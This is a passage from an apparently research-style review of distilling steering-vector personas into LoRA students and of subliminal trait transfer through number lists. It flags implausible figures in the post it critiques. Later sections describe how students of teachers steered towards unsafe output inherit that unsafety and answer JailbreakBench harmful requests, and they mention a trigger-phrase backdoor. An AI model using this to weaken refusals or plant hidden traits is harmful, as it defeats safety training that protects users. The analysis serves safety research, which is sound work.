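Most of the post's figures end in three decimals that count up or down, with 0 following 9. This is true of all 16 figures for the four students, which are a mean and a standard deviation for each of the two scores. The rank-8 student, for instance, has a trait score of 72.345 ± 16.789 and a coherence score of 94.567 ± 4.321. About 2% of random three-digit endings form such a run, so a set of 16 would most likely contain none. Every figure in the data-size series has the same pattern, as does every figure for the five layers other than layer 16. The trait scores for those five layers include 23.456, 56.789 and 78.901.

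The scores for unsteered models look different. Makwana tested several small models before steering anything, and one of them, Qwen3-0.6B, has a trait score of 0.036 ± 0.501. If one of 200 answers scored about 7 and the rest scored zero, the result would be almost exactly that.

The steered teacher's mean trait score and mean coherence are both given as 93.927, which could be a copying error. An error in the trait score would change every recovered fraction, because that score is the denominator. At the neighbouring steering strengths, 1.5 and 2.5, the teacher's trait scores are 78.5 and 96.2. If its true score lay between those, the rank-32 student's fraction could be anything from 0.93 to 1.14. Makwana also describes the rank-32 student's coherence as slightly better than the teacher's, although the student's is lower (93.2 against 93.9).

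The adapter sizes don't fit the description either. Makwana reports 4.2 million trainable parameters at rank 8, with LoRA on the attention and MLP matrices. At that rank, each layer needs about 57,000 parameters for each of its two 3,584 by 3,584 attention matrices, and more for each of its three larger MLP matrices. Over 28 layers, that adds up to more than 8 million.

It is unclear from these defects how the numbers were produced. Placeholder values or copying mistakes could explain some of the defects, and the training may well have worked. But no repository, training log or set of model answers appears to be public, so nobody can recompute the scores. The scores should not count as evidence that the gap is three points or that it shrinks as the rank increases.

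Even reliable scores would have left most of the question unanswered. The experiment covered one trait and did not test knowledge, mathematics or any other capability. Coherence is a poor substitute for such tests because a fluent answer can be wrong. Makwana did not look for off-target behaviour, and the test questions were all written to bring out the trait, so the scores don't show how an "evil" student handles a request for a recipe or code. Each student also seems to come from a single training run, so a difference of a few points between ranks could be due to chance.

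The experiment lacks a control student trained on the unsteered model's answers, which matters more for coherence than for the trait. Such a student would probably still score close to zero for evil, but it might lose some coherence. In that case, part of the other students' drop in coherence would come from distillation rather than from the persona.

### Two explanations for the remaining gap

Makwana offers two reasons why even the student whose weights were all trained ended up 2.7 points below its teacher. The figures aren't enough to establish that this gap exists, but either reason could apply to other students.

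The first explanation is that steering affects tokens differently depending on context, whereas the trained weights learn an average effect. This is not very convincing as it stands. The steering vector is the same at every response token, and only its effects in later layers vary. The effects of a weight change also vary with context, so the student doesn't have to learn an average, although limited training might leave it with one.

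To test whether the student learned an average of steering's effect, an experimenter could run the unsteered model, the teacher and the student over the same new responses. At each token, they would measure how far steering moves the teacher's probabilities and how far distillation moves the student's. If the student had learned an average, its probabilities would move too much where steering has little effect and too little where it has the most. If the student fell short by a similar proportion at every token, that explanation would be wrong.

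The second explanation is that some of the vector's effects are hard to reproduce by changing the weights. A constant offset is hard to reproduce if only matrices can change, but this may not matter on real text. To test this explanation, an experimenter could give the student a trainable bias after layer 16, active only on response tokens, and train it with and without LoRA. This student could copy the teacher perfectly, so any remaining gap would come from the training or the data. If the gap closed, the missing constant would be the likely cause.

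If the weights can't express the effect, the training loss should also stay well above zero, even on answers the student has seen many times. If the loss is near zero on those answers but a gap remains on new questions, that would suggest too little training data.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) offers some evidence from students trained on a different kind of text, lists of numbers written by steered teachers. On average, the students' LoRA weights added something close to the teacher's vector at the layer where the teacher was steered. A bare vector trained on the same lists passed on the trait more strongly than LoRA did, which fits the idea that a constant offset is easier to learn directly as a vector than through LoRA weights. But the bare vector's learning rate was also 100 times higher, so the comparison does not isolate what the weights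 can express.

### Prompt Baking and later work with prompted teachers

The method predates its use with persona vectors. Makwana says the project was modeled on *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), which used a system prompt where Makwana used a vector. *Prompt Baking* trains a student through LoRA to behave as if the prompt were present, and its loss has the same form as Makwana's.

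One of their prompts told a Llama 3 model to be always sad. During training, the student's negative sentiment rose smoothly to the prompted model's level, and stopping early produced a moderately sad model rather than one that switched between neutral and miserable answers. They also compared the probabilities the two models assigned to the same responses. The r² for this comparison rose from −16.24 to 0.96 according to the main text, but from 0.69 to 0.98 according to the figure's caption. The two may use different definitions, since a squared correlation can't be negative. If the caption is right, the models already agreed fairly well before training, so a high r² is weaker evidence of a match than it seems.

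Task scores are easier to interpret. When the prompt contained worked examples, students came within 1.4% of the prompted model's accuracy on each of six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. When the prompt gave instructions, they came within 8%. Facts transferred less completely. On 20 questions about a news event after the model's training cutoff, accuracy was 5% without help, 65% with the headline in the prompt and 55% after training. The recovered fraction was 0.83, without a control.

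Bhargava and colleagues also checked for side effects, which Makwana did not. Training on one benchmark's examples lowered accuracy on the others by at most 3.4%. However, preliminary tests showed two side effects that accuracy scores would not capture: some students brought up, unprompted, the news they had just learned, and partly trained students sometimes invented related details.

In long conversations, the students kept their personas almost constant while the prompted models drifted. This stability makes the students more useful but less faithful copies of the prompted models. A steered teacher might not drift in the same way, because the steering vector is added at every token.

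Later experiments found larger departures from the teacher. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a prompt for medical questions into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model's accuracy was 46.4% without the prompt and 52.6% with it. A student trained on the teacher's text reached 58.5%, and one trained on its own text reached 62.3%. The recovered fractions are 1.95 and 2.56, so the more accurate student was further from the teacher's accuracy. Ye and colleagues report no control student, which might have shown how much of the gain came from practice with medical questions. They also reversed the direction of the KL divergence when they switched to student-written text, so the difference between the two students could come from either change or both.

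The teacher has to stay fixed during training. In an experiment on a puzzle game, a student with a frozen teacher solved 53.9% of the puzzles, while a model that served as its own teacher and changed during training solved 18.8%. Anyone distilling a persona could easily let the teacher change by mistake, because the steered teacher and the student start from the same weights.

The effect of giving a student its old prompt again is less clear. Bhargava and colleagues found that this often raised scores further. With the prompt restored, their student scored 1.4 points above the original model's published result of 79.6% on school mathematics. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that in 8 of 14 combinations of task and model, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and made the student get wrong some questions it had answered correctly without it. They point out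 that the training loss covers only the student's behaviour without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt is unconstrained. When they added a term that penalised differences between the two, the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned fell by 7.2 points on average.

The loss for a persona student also does not constrain what happens when someone steers the student again or uses a system prompt to request the trait. Either could produce a much stronger persona than the teacher's, or a broken one. The results with prompts may not predict which, since Hadley and Gultepe found that students of prompted teachers, unlike students of steered teachers, did not learn anything resembling a steering vector.

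## Students trained on number sequences from steered teachers

Makwana trained students on answers full of the trait and tested them on similar questions, so the students could have scored well by copying the teacher's wording. In 2026, several groups ran a stricter test by training students on text in which the trait never appears, mostly lists of numbers. These students usually learned something close to the teacher's steering vector, but they did not always behave like the teacher.

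### Subliminal learning

A language model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to make a teacher model love an animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student on those lists. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often. Students built on a different base model did not reliably pick up the preference, so the lists probably carry patterns specific to one model rather than general meaning.

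*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with stricter filtering. A Claude model discarded any number list with a possible allusion to cats, such as a 9 for a cat's nine lives. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the cat as its favourite animal 2.0% of the time. After training on 10,000 lists from a cat-loving copy of itself, it did so 67.7% of the time, averaged over six runs (95% interval 49.0 to 86.4). When Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes were trained on the same lists, the rate rose by no more than 0.7 percentage points in any of them. The method also transfers manners of speaking. When asked to describe itself, a student of a pirate teacher began "Aye matey, I be Captain Jack".

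Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering vectors. The teacher's system prompt shifts its activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. The student can match those numbers by shifting its own activations in the same direction. If the student is the same model as the teacher, that direction also affects what it writes about animals, so it picks up the teacher's preference. A different model represents cats along other directions, so training on the numbers doesn't give it the preference.

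### Four measures of a steered student

If the explanation is right, a teacher with a steering vector and no special prompt should work as well. Blank and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their test amounts to persona distillation with unusual training text. Five of their vectors gave the teacher a clear trait: happiness, pirate speech, Shakespearean language, a love of nature, or conciseness. Two others, for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, produced the trait less than 20% of the time. They also used three random vectors and three picked at random from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of directions.

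They scaled each vector to length 1, multiplied it by a steering strength between 40 and 150, and added it at layer 16 or 20. They steered only the prompt tokens, the reverse of Makwana's arrangement, so the vector affected the response mainly through attention. Each teacher generated 100,000 lists, and three rank-8 LoRA students per vector were trained for ten passes over the data. The training data contained only the numbers, not the teacher's probabilities for alternative tokens.

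One of the four measures, the semantic shift rate, concerns behaviour. The student and the original model answer ordinary prompts, and a judge model decides whether each student answer has moved towards the trait. The rate is the share of answers that have. Because the judgement is yes or no, a student that uses a little pirate talk in its answers can get the same rate as one that talks like a pirate throughout.

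Cross-entropy measures how well the student predicts text that the steered teacher wrote. It is the average of −log Q(yᵢ) over the tokens, where Q(yᵢ) is the student's probability for the token that came next. Blank and colleagues computed it for the original model, the student and the steered teacher, on number lists and ordinary text. A faithful student's cross-entropy should fall from the original model's level towards the teacher's.

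The other two measures compare activations. A cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The activation-difference cosine compares the change that steering makes with the change that training makes, at layer 22:

cos(h_steered − h_original, h_student − h_original)

Layer 22 comes after the steered layers, so this includes what the network has done with the vector by then. Empirical activation similarity (EAS) compares the student's average change with the steering vector v itself, at the steered layer:

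EAS = cos(v, average of (h_student − h_original))

Neither cosine measures the size of a shift. Suppose steering shifts the activations by (10, 0) and training shifts the student's by (1, 1.73). The cosine is 0.5, but the student has moved only a tenth as far as the teacher in the teacher's direction, and it has moved further in a direction the teacher didn't use. The squared cosine is the share of the squared shift that lies along the vector, so at an EAS of 0.5 that share is a quarter.

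### Vectors that transfer without a trait

Every student learned its teacher's vector to some degree, even when the vector was random. EAS passed 0.5 for all of them within 1,000 training steps. All students also predicted their teacher's number lists better than the original model did, and their activations at layer 22 moved in a direction similar to the teacher's. But only students of teachers with a clear trait changed their behaviour on ordinary prompts.

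A high EAS is therefore poor evidence that a student has acquired a persona. A student without the trait may also still be a good copy of its teacher. The baby-talk vector rarely produced baby talk in the teacher on ordinary prompts, so a student that doesn't use it either is close to its teacher. Someone who looked only for the trait would mistake this for a failed transfer.

The same pattern appeared with prompted teachers. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues computed a vector from the system prompt, steered the original model with it, and recorded how often the model named the animal. They also trained a student on numbers from the prompted teacher. Students tended to learn preferences for the animals whose vectors worked well, with a correlation of 0.752. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model name the animal, and no student learned those preferences.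 The peacock vector worked well, but its student needed ten passes over the data instead of two. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gave similar results.

Anyone planning a persona distillation can use this as a preliminary test that takes little compute, since a vector that has little effect when added directly is unlikely to have more through a student. But the correlation doesn't measure how much of the effect carries over to the student. It would be perfect even if every student showed the trait exactly half as often as its steered model. Measuring that loss requires a transfer ratio, which is the student's effect divided by the teacher's.

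### Removing and restoring the vector

Similar activations could be a by-product of training rather than the source of the trait. To test this, Blank and colleagues added the student's average change in activations, v_student, to the original model, in experiments where the teacher had a system prompt. The model began to favour the animal without any training, so the vector is at least partly sufficient for the trait.

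To find out whether the student needs the vector, they removed what training had added along it. Setting the whole component to zero would also delete whatever the original model had there, and might disrupt the student for unrelated reasons. They instead put back the original model's value:

h′ = h_student + v̂(v̂ᵀh_original − v̂ᵀh_student)

Here v̂ is v_student scaled to length 1. If the student's component along v̂ is 7 and the original model's is 2, the intervention subtracts 5 from the student's component and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. The intervention removed over half of the trait.

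Interventions on the teacher gave clearer results. When Blank and colleagues removed the prompt's vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference, even with the prompt still in place. When they removed the prompt and added the vector, students acquired the preference. The findings also held for computer code, for paraphrases of ordinary text and for LoRA ranks of 8, 16 and 64.

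One teacher had the preference in its weights, from training on 400 questions and answers. Its student named the cat 19.2% of the time after nine passes over the data. Adding the student's vector to the original model reproduced 58% of the preference, and taking it out of the student removed more than 80%. These percentages can add up to more than 100% because a model's answers don't change in proportion to a vector's size. A direction can therefore be nearly indispensable in the student without being enough to reproduce the full preference in the original model.

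The sufficiency tests may also overstate the vector's effect. Blank and colleagues chose the layer by performance on held-out data and used different strengths in different experiments. They added seven times the measured vector at a single layer for students trained on code. Some version of the student's vector can therefore produce the trait, but the tests don't show that the student's own shift, at its actual size, fully accounts for the trait.

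The conference abstract describes subliminal learning as "mediated" by a single steering vector, while the full paper describes it as "primarily mediated". The paper acknowledges that neither adding nor removing the student's vector accounts for the whole cat preference in Qwen, and that the effect is much weaker in Gemma-3-4b-it. The effect was also less clear in Qwen after ten passes over the data than after two.

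### Prompts as steering vectors

Most of these interventions used prompted teachers, so they are evidence about persona distillation only if a prompt acts much like a vector. Blank and colleagues tested how well the original model predicts the numbers written by a teacher prompted to love cats when a vector is added to the model. Without the vector or the prompt, the model's cross-entropy on those numbers was 0.727 per token. The cat prompt lowered it by 0.141. Adding the vector at one token position, the tag that opens the response, lowered it by 0.045, or 32% as much. That is a lot for one vector at one position, but it leaves about two thirds of the prompt's effect on the numbers unreproduced.

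Prompts act unevenly across tokens, as Heyman and Vandeputte found, which is one reason to expect such a shortfall. They measured how far ordinary steering departs from a prompt's effect with a relative error:

‖prompt's shift − steering's shift‖ / ‖prompt's shift‖

Without steering, the error is 1. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, steering at one layer gave an error above 1 at that layer, so the activations were further from the prompted model's than without steering. The error dropped below 1 in later layers, which suggests that the network partly corrects the mismatch.

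They then built a replacement that varies its strength from token to token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, wᵀh + b) · z

The vector z sets the steering direction, while w and b determine the steering strength from the current activations. Training adjusts all three until the activations resemble those of the prompted model. The table gives trait scores averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with each method matched to the prompt's coherence.

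| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Standard persona vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector, varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

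Varying the steering strength helped in every model when steering was applied at a single layer. It made little difference with steering at all layers, where constant vectors matched or beat the prompt in two of the three models. Constant vectors can therefore reproduce a trait even when no single one closely matches the prompt's effect on the model's activations. Formatting instructions were harder to reproduce, and for several of them, training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, so a single direction per layer was probably not enough. Heyman and Vandeputte studied single instructions, and a full system prompt may be even harder to replace.

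This makes evidence from prompted teachers less direct, but it doesn't count against distilling a steered teacher, whose vector is constant by construction. Hadley and Gultepe found nothing like a steering vector in students of prompted teachers, whereas Blank and colleagues found one that was partly responsible for the trait. The two groups agree about students of steered teachers.

### Rank, data and the system prompt

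In the experiments with prompted teachers, full fine-tuning gave students no preference beyond what the original model already had. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and found that LoRA rank also matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 lists from teachers with various favourite animals. The table shows how often, in per cent, each student named its teacher's animal.

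| Animal | Untrained | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 29.3 |

Nief and colleagues found that the preference for each animal is strongest at some middle rank, but they used one learning rate for every rank, and the best learning rate depends on the rank. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Feng (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. Models trained at low ranks then learned the preference from 10,000 lists, though models trained at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning still did not. With 250,000 lists, models learned it at every LoRA rank, and full fine-tuning came close to LoRA as the data grew to a million lists.

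Training repeatedly on the same lists worked less well than adding new ones. At high ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800. Feng also found that Blank and colleagues had used the same random seed for every list in their released cat data. The first numbers in those lists were about as varied as random draws from 100 values, compared with nearly 800 in fresh data. Some of the earlier failures may therefore be due to repetitive data as well as the training method.

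Full fine-tuning seems to pass on traits more easily when the teacher is steered. Blank and colleagues found that it did pass on their steered teachers' traits, though less often than LoRA, with an EAS above 0.3 for every trait. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also succeeded with full fine-tuning in four models, using 10,000 lists per student. They had trained each teacher's vector to make a chosen phrase as likely as possible, then steered as strongly as they could without spoiling the lists, so the signal in their data was probably stronger than a prompt would give. The students' activations shifted mainly at the layers where the teacher had been steered, and steering the teacher at later layers moved the peak to later layers too.

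A change in the system prompt can undo the transfer. Nief and colleagues trained their students with Qwen's default system prompt. The rank-8 cat student named the cat 39.0% of the time with that prompt, 2.6% with an empty one and 1.0% with one that called the model ChatGPT. A wolf student trained with the ChatGPT prompt fell from 97.9% to 0.9% when they replaced that prompt with Qwen's. Most of the effect came from the LoRA's action on the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little remained when they switched the LoRA off at that word alone.

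A steered teacher receives its vector regardless of the system prompt. A student whose persona depends on one system prompt could match the teacher in testing, then lose the persona when a developer changes the prompt. These students learned only from number sequences generated by prompted teachers, so training on varied conversations might produce a persona that depends less on the prompt. Testing a student under several system prompts would be an easy way to check.

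A student can also begin to learn a trait before it shows up in sampled answers. In one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily from the start, but the model almost never said "cat" in its first thousand steps. The sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens, so the word could not appear until its probability passed a threshold. A persona student that seems to have learned nothing may therefore have learned the trait, but not quite enough for it to appear in sampled answers.

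### The dispute over optimisers

Blank and colleagues found that students trained with Adam learned to prefer cats and students trained with plain gradient descent did not. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with unusually large gradients don't move much further than the rest. The difference in preference remained when the learning rates were adjusted so that both groups reached a similar training loss, so two students can fit the teacher's text about equally well and still differ in the trait.

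According to Blank and colleagues, the gradient on the cat-loving teacher's numbers has a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector. A small fraction of LoRA weights have very large gradients, and under plain gradient descent their updates overwhelm that component. To test this, Blank and colleagues recorded Adam's scaling for each weight and applied it to plain gradient descent. They kept the individual scaling only for the 10% of weights that Adam scales down most, and gave all the others one average value. The preference still transferred, even when they froze that 10% at zero, so Adam seems to help mainly by keeping those weights from dominating the updates.

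Other groups dispute that Adam is necessary. Nief and colleagues report that plain gradient descent transferred preferences about as well as Adam, at a similar training loss. Morgulis and Hewitt also achieved transfer from steered teachers with plain gradient descent, after an extensive search for good settings. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the result using Nief and colleagues' settings. The two successes are stronger evidence than the one failure, which may only mean that nobody found the right learning rate. Adam probably makes transfer easier without being essential.

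Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, used plain gradient descent throughout, on a much simpler student. They froze the model and trained a single vector s to match the teacher's vector v. The student recovered v almost exactly from a few hundred lists when it learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, but fell well short even with tens of thousands of lists when it learned only from the numbers the teacher had picked. Their success with plain gradient descent is compatible with Blank and colleagues' explanation, because this student has no LoRA weights that could dominate.

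The reason is that some parts of the vector barely affect the numbers. For small vectors, each training step changes s by approximately

ηF(v − s)

where η is the learning rate and the matrix F measures how strongly a shift in each direction changes the predicted numbers. Along a direction where F has the value λ, the share of v recovered after k steps is

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

If η = 0.5 and v = (1, 1), with λ = 1 for the first component and 0.01 for the second, the student has 99.9% of the first component and 5% of the second after ten steps. After 1,000 steps, it also has 99% of the second.

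Training on sampled numbers adds random error, because the teacher could easily have generated different ones. With N tokens of training data, the variance of this error after long training is about 1/(Nλ). With 100 tokens, its standard deviation is 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second, where it is as large as the component the student is meant to learn. With 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation in the second direction falls to 0.1. Extra data therefore helps mostly by averaging out the error.

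Training for too long on too few lists should then make the student worse, and it did. With 500 lists, the student's error was smallest after 100 steps and then grew, while with 8,000 lists it was smallest after 880 steps. New answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as answers to new prompts.

These results support Makwana's loss, which used the teacher's full probabilities. They may not fully carry over, because Chen, Ding and colleagues kept their vectors short so that the approximation would hold. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vector's length was at most 0.5 at each of 24 layers, whereas Blank and colleagues added vectors of length 40 to 150 at one layer. A LoRA student also has to find weights that imitate the vector, while this student could equal it.

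### Vectors extracted from adapters

If a LoRA student has learned a steering vector, it should be possible to extract the vector from the LoRA and use it alone. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, with models that had drawn general conclusions from narrow training data. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2, then tested whether it could describe the function. In another, they trained it to choose risky options, then asked about its attitude to risk. None of these models had a steered teacher, so there was no original vector to recover.

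A rank-64 LoRA trained on a single layer added vectors to the activations that nearly all lay along one line, with cosines close to 1 or −1. The vectors were measured at 40 tokens, half from the training data and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. A rank-64 LoRA can add vectors in 64 independent directions, so the trained LoRA was much simpler than its rank allowed. But the cosines don't show that the vectors had the same size, or even the same sign, so the LoRA need not act like a constant vector.

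Wang, Engels and colleagues then turned the additions into a constant vector, either by averaging their directions or by taking their main axis, and set its length to their average strength. These vectors matched the LoRA on the function task when the LoRA was in an early layer, but overall their results varied more and they generalised less well. Vectors trained directly on the tasks did as well as LoRA or better, except on one task where every method failed. A constant vector could therefore produce the behaviour, and the extraction lost something specific to how the LoRA produced it.

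A constant vector can also produce behaviour that varies with the input. In the task on which every method failed, the model had to choose risky options when a trigger phrase was present and safe ones otherwise. It never learned to report that it had a trigger, but a single vector, added at the last token whether or not the phrase was present, made it choose correctly on nearly all new examples. The vector seems to change what the last token attends to, so its effect depends on the rest of the text.

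Vectors trained directly for the same function also differed between training runs, often with low cosine similarity. The network evidently has several directions that produce much the same answers. A persona student might likewise reproduce the teacher's behaviour through different internal changes, in which case a low EAS would not mean that the student had failed to copy it.

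## Transfer measured at five steering strengths

The experiments with number lists mostly tested whether a trait reaches the student at all. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a steering effect passes to the student, and how that amount changes as the steering gets stronger. They steered two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, towards less safe behaviour at five strengths, and trained students only on answers to harmless prompts. Then they gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test of whether models refuse such requests, and had GPT-4.1 label every answer safe or unsafe.

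Unsafe behaviour only loosely counts as a persona, but this experiment included a control student and tested a behaviour that was not requested in the training data. Makwana's experiment did neither.

### The control student

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier work in which the rate of unsafe answers rose sharply, sometimes after as few as 100 harmless examples. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Among the 138 fine-tuned models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), harmless training weakened refusal in some but not others. Because the effect varies, a researcher can't simply subtract a standard correction for fine-tuning.

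König and colleagues measured the correction with a control student, which was trained on the unsteered model's answers. Both students started from the same model and trained on answers to the same prompts. The only planned difference was whether the teacher was steered. If training on harmless prompts makes a model less likely to refuse, that effect should appear in both students, and subtracting one student's score from the other's removes it.

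Matching the prompts matters because filtering can otherwise leave the two students with different training questions. If a steered teacher garbled its answers to long questions and a researcher discarded them, its student would train mostly on short questions while the control student trained on everything. Keeping only prompts with a usable answer from both teachers prevents this. The answers can still differ in length or tone, but steering caused those differences, so they belong in its measured effect.

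A control can also show that an observed effect has two sources. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) used a control with student models that carry out tasks as agents. Part of the change in the students' behaviour came from distillation in general, and it disappeared when the agents could investigate before acting. The part specific to the unsafe teacher remained. Without a control, both parts would have looked like behaviour inherited from the teacher.

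### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio, written τ, is the recovered fraction applied to rates of unsafe answers: the student's change from its control, divided by the teacher's change from the unsteered model. For Qwen2.5 at the strongest setting, the percentages of unsafe answers were:

| | Without steering | With steering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4 | 92 | 88 |
| Student | 6 | 60 | 54 |

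In the student row, "without steering" means the control student, and "with steering" means the student of the steered teacher. Neither student was steered during the test. The ratio is

τ = (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 54 / 88 = 0.61

The control made little difference here because distillation alone had added two points. The student would have had a ratio of 0.64 if measured against the unsteered model. But its ratio would have been only 0.34 if harmless training had raised the control student's rate to 30%.

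In one example from Qwen2.5 at a strength of −0.20, the control student turned a harmful request into a warning, while the steered teacher's student complied. The strengths are negative, so −0.20 is stronger steering than −0.05.

Qwen2.5's ratio rose steadily with steering strength, from 0.32 to 0.61. Llama-2's students barely changed until steering had heavily altered their teacher, and then the ratio reached 0.25 to 0.32. In both models, a large gap between teacher and student remained even at the strongest steering.

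The Llama-2 ratio at a strength of −0.05 has to be set aside. The teacher's rate differed from the unsteered model's by one percentage point, and the student's differed from the control's by the same amount, so the ratio is 1.00, the value for perfect transfer. With 100 requests, each difference is one answer, and a different label on one student answer could have moved the ratio to 0 or 2. Averaging the ratios from all five strengths would give this meaningless ratio as much weight as the others, including the one at −0.20, where the teacher gave unsafe answers to 94% of requests. A results table should show the four rates behind each ratio so that readers can see when the denominator is too small to use.

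### From rates to strengths

Plotting the teacher's unsafe-answer rate against steering strength gives a dose-response curve. Instead of dividing rates, a researcher can use this curve to find the steering strength at which the teacher would score the same as the student. If that is half the strength used to train the student, the student has received half the dose.

The two descriptions can differ greatly because the curve isn't straight. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified language model that the probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off as steering gets stronger. They also found mostly S-shaped curves in eleven real models, using concepts such as evil, joy and depression. The exceptions included cases where strong steering made the model produce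 stray punctuation.

An S-shaped curve can create a threshold in the student even if the share of the dose that transfers never changes. Take an invented teacher that gives unsafe answers to 0% of requests at strength 1, 5% at strength 2, 50% at strength 3, 95% at strength 4 and 100% at strength 6. Its student always behaves like the teacher at half strength:

| Teacher's strength | Teacher's rate | Student's rate | Transfer ratio |
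|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 6 | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The student seems to resist and then give way, but it received half the dose every time.

Matching the real students to their teachers' curves in the same way puts the Qwen2.5 students at about 0.6 to 0.7 of their teachers' strength, and the Llama-2 students at about 0.4 to 0.6 from −0.15 onwards. The two models are closer on this scale than in their transfer ratios, and much of Llama-2's threshold could come from the shape of its teacher's curve. These estimates are rough because they depend on interpolating steep curves between only five strengths.

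They also rely on the assumption that the student resembles a more weakly steered teacher, which a researcher could check by measuring a second behaviour. If a student's unsafe answers match the teacher's at half strength, its other changes should match at half strength too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text roughly in proportion to the square of the strength, when the strength is small. Such a student should then have about a quarter of the damage its teacher has at full strength. If it had more, it would differ from its teacher in more than the strength of the steering.

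### Does safety training explain the threshold?

König and colleagues attribute the threshold to Llama-2's safety training, which would suppress the unsafe behaviour until the signal in the data was strong enough to overcome it.

Morgulis and Hewitt have some evidence for this kind of suppression. Besides favourite animals, they steered teachers towards whole phrases such as "You should rob a store". Students trained on the teachers' number lists still gave the phrases low probabilities. Yet a vector trained on the same lists came close to the teacher's original vector, so the lists did contain the signal. Morgulis and Hewitt conclude that the students' safety training and priors kept the phrases from appearing. But their results can't separate the effect of safety training from ordinary improbability, because any exact phrase of several words is improbable to begin with, and one of the phrases,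 "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", is more false than dangerous.

Results with harmless preferences count against the explanation, since safety training isn't meant to suppress a fondness for owls. When Morgulis and Hewitt used prompted teachers, animal preferences transferred in Qwen2.5 but not in the other three models they tested, one of which was a small Llama. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) sorted number lists from an owl-loving teacher into six groups by how much more probable the owl prompt made each list, then trained a student on each group. The groups produced clearly different owl preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only the group with the strongest signal had any advantage, a pattern closer to a threshold.

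Llama models can pick up a teacher's preferences through such training. Hadley and Gultepe also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on lists from prompted teachers, and the trained students chose the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. They used 30,000 lists and tuned the training settings for each combination of model and teacher type, so the training procedure may matter as much as the model. Steered teachers also passed on animal preferences in all four of Morgulis and Hewitt's models. None of these experiments used Llama-2, whose safety training may be unusually strong.

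Liu and colleagues' theory suggests another source of a threshold. They split the student's movement towards the trait into two parts:

movement = accumulated signal + everything else

"Everything else" includes random variation between examples and side effects of the optimiser. The theory guarantees that the student moves towards the trait only when the signal is larger than this remainder. Single examples carry very little signal. The signal's strength in a list correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step on that list moved the model. Across ten students trained on groups of lists with different signal strengths, the correlation with movement after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. A weakly steered teacher might therefore give its student too little signal for the amount of training, whether or not safety training adds resistance.

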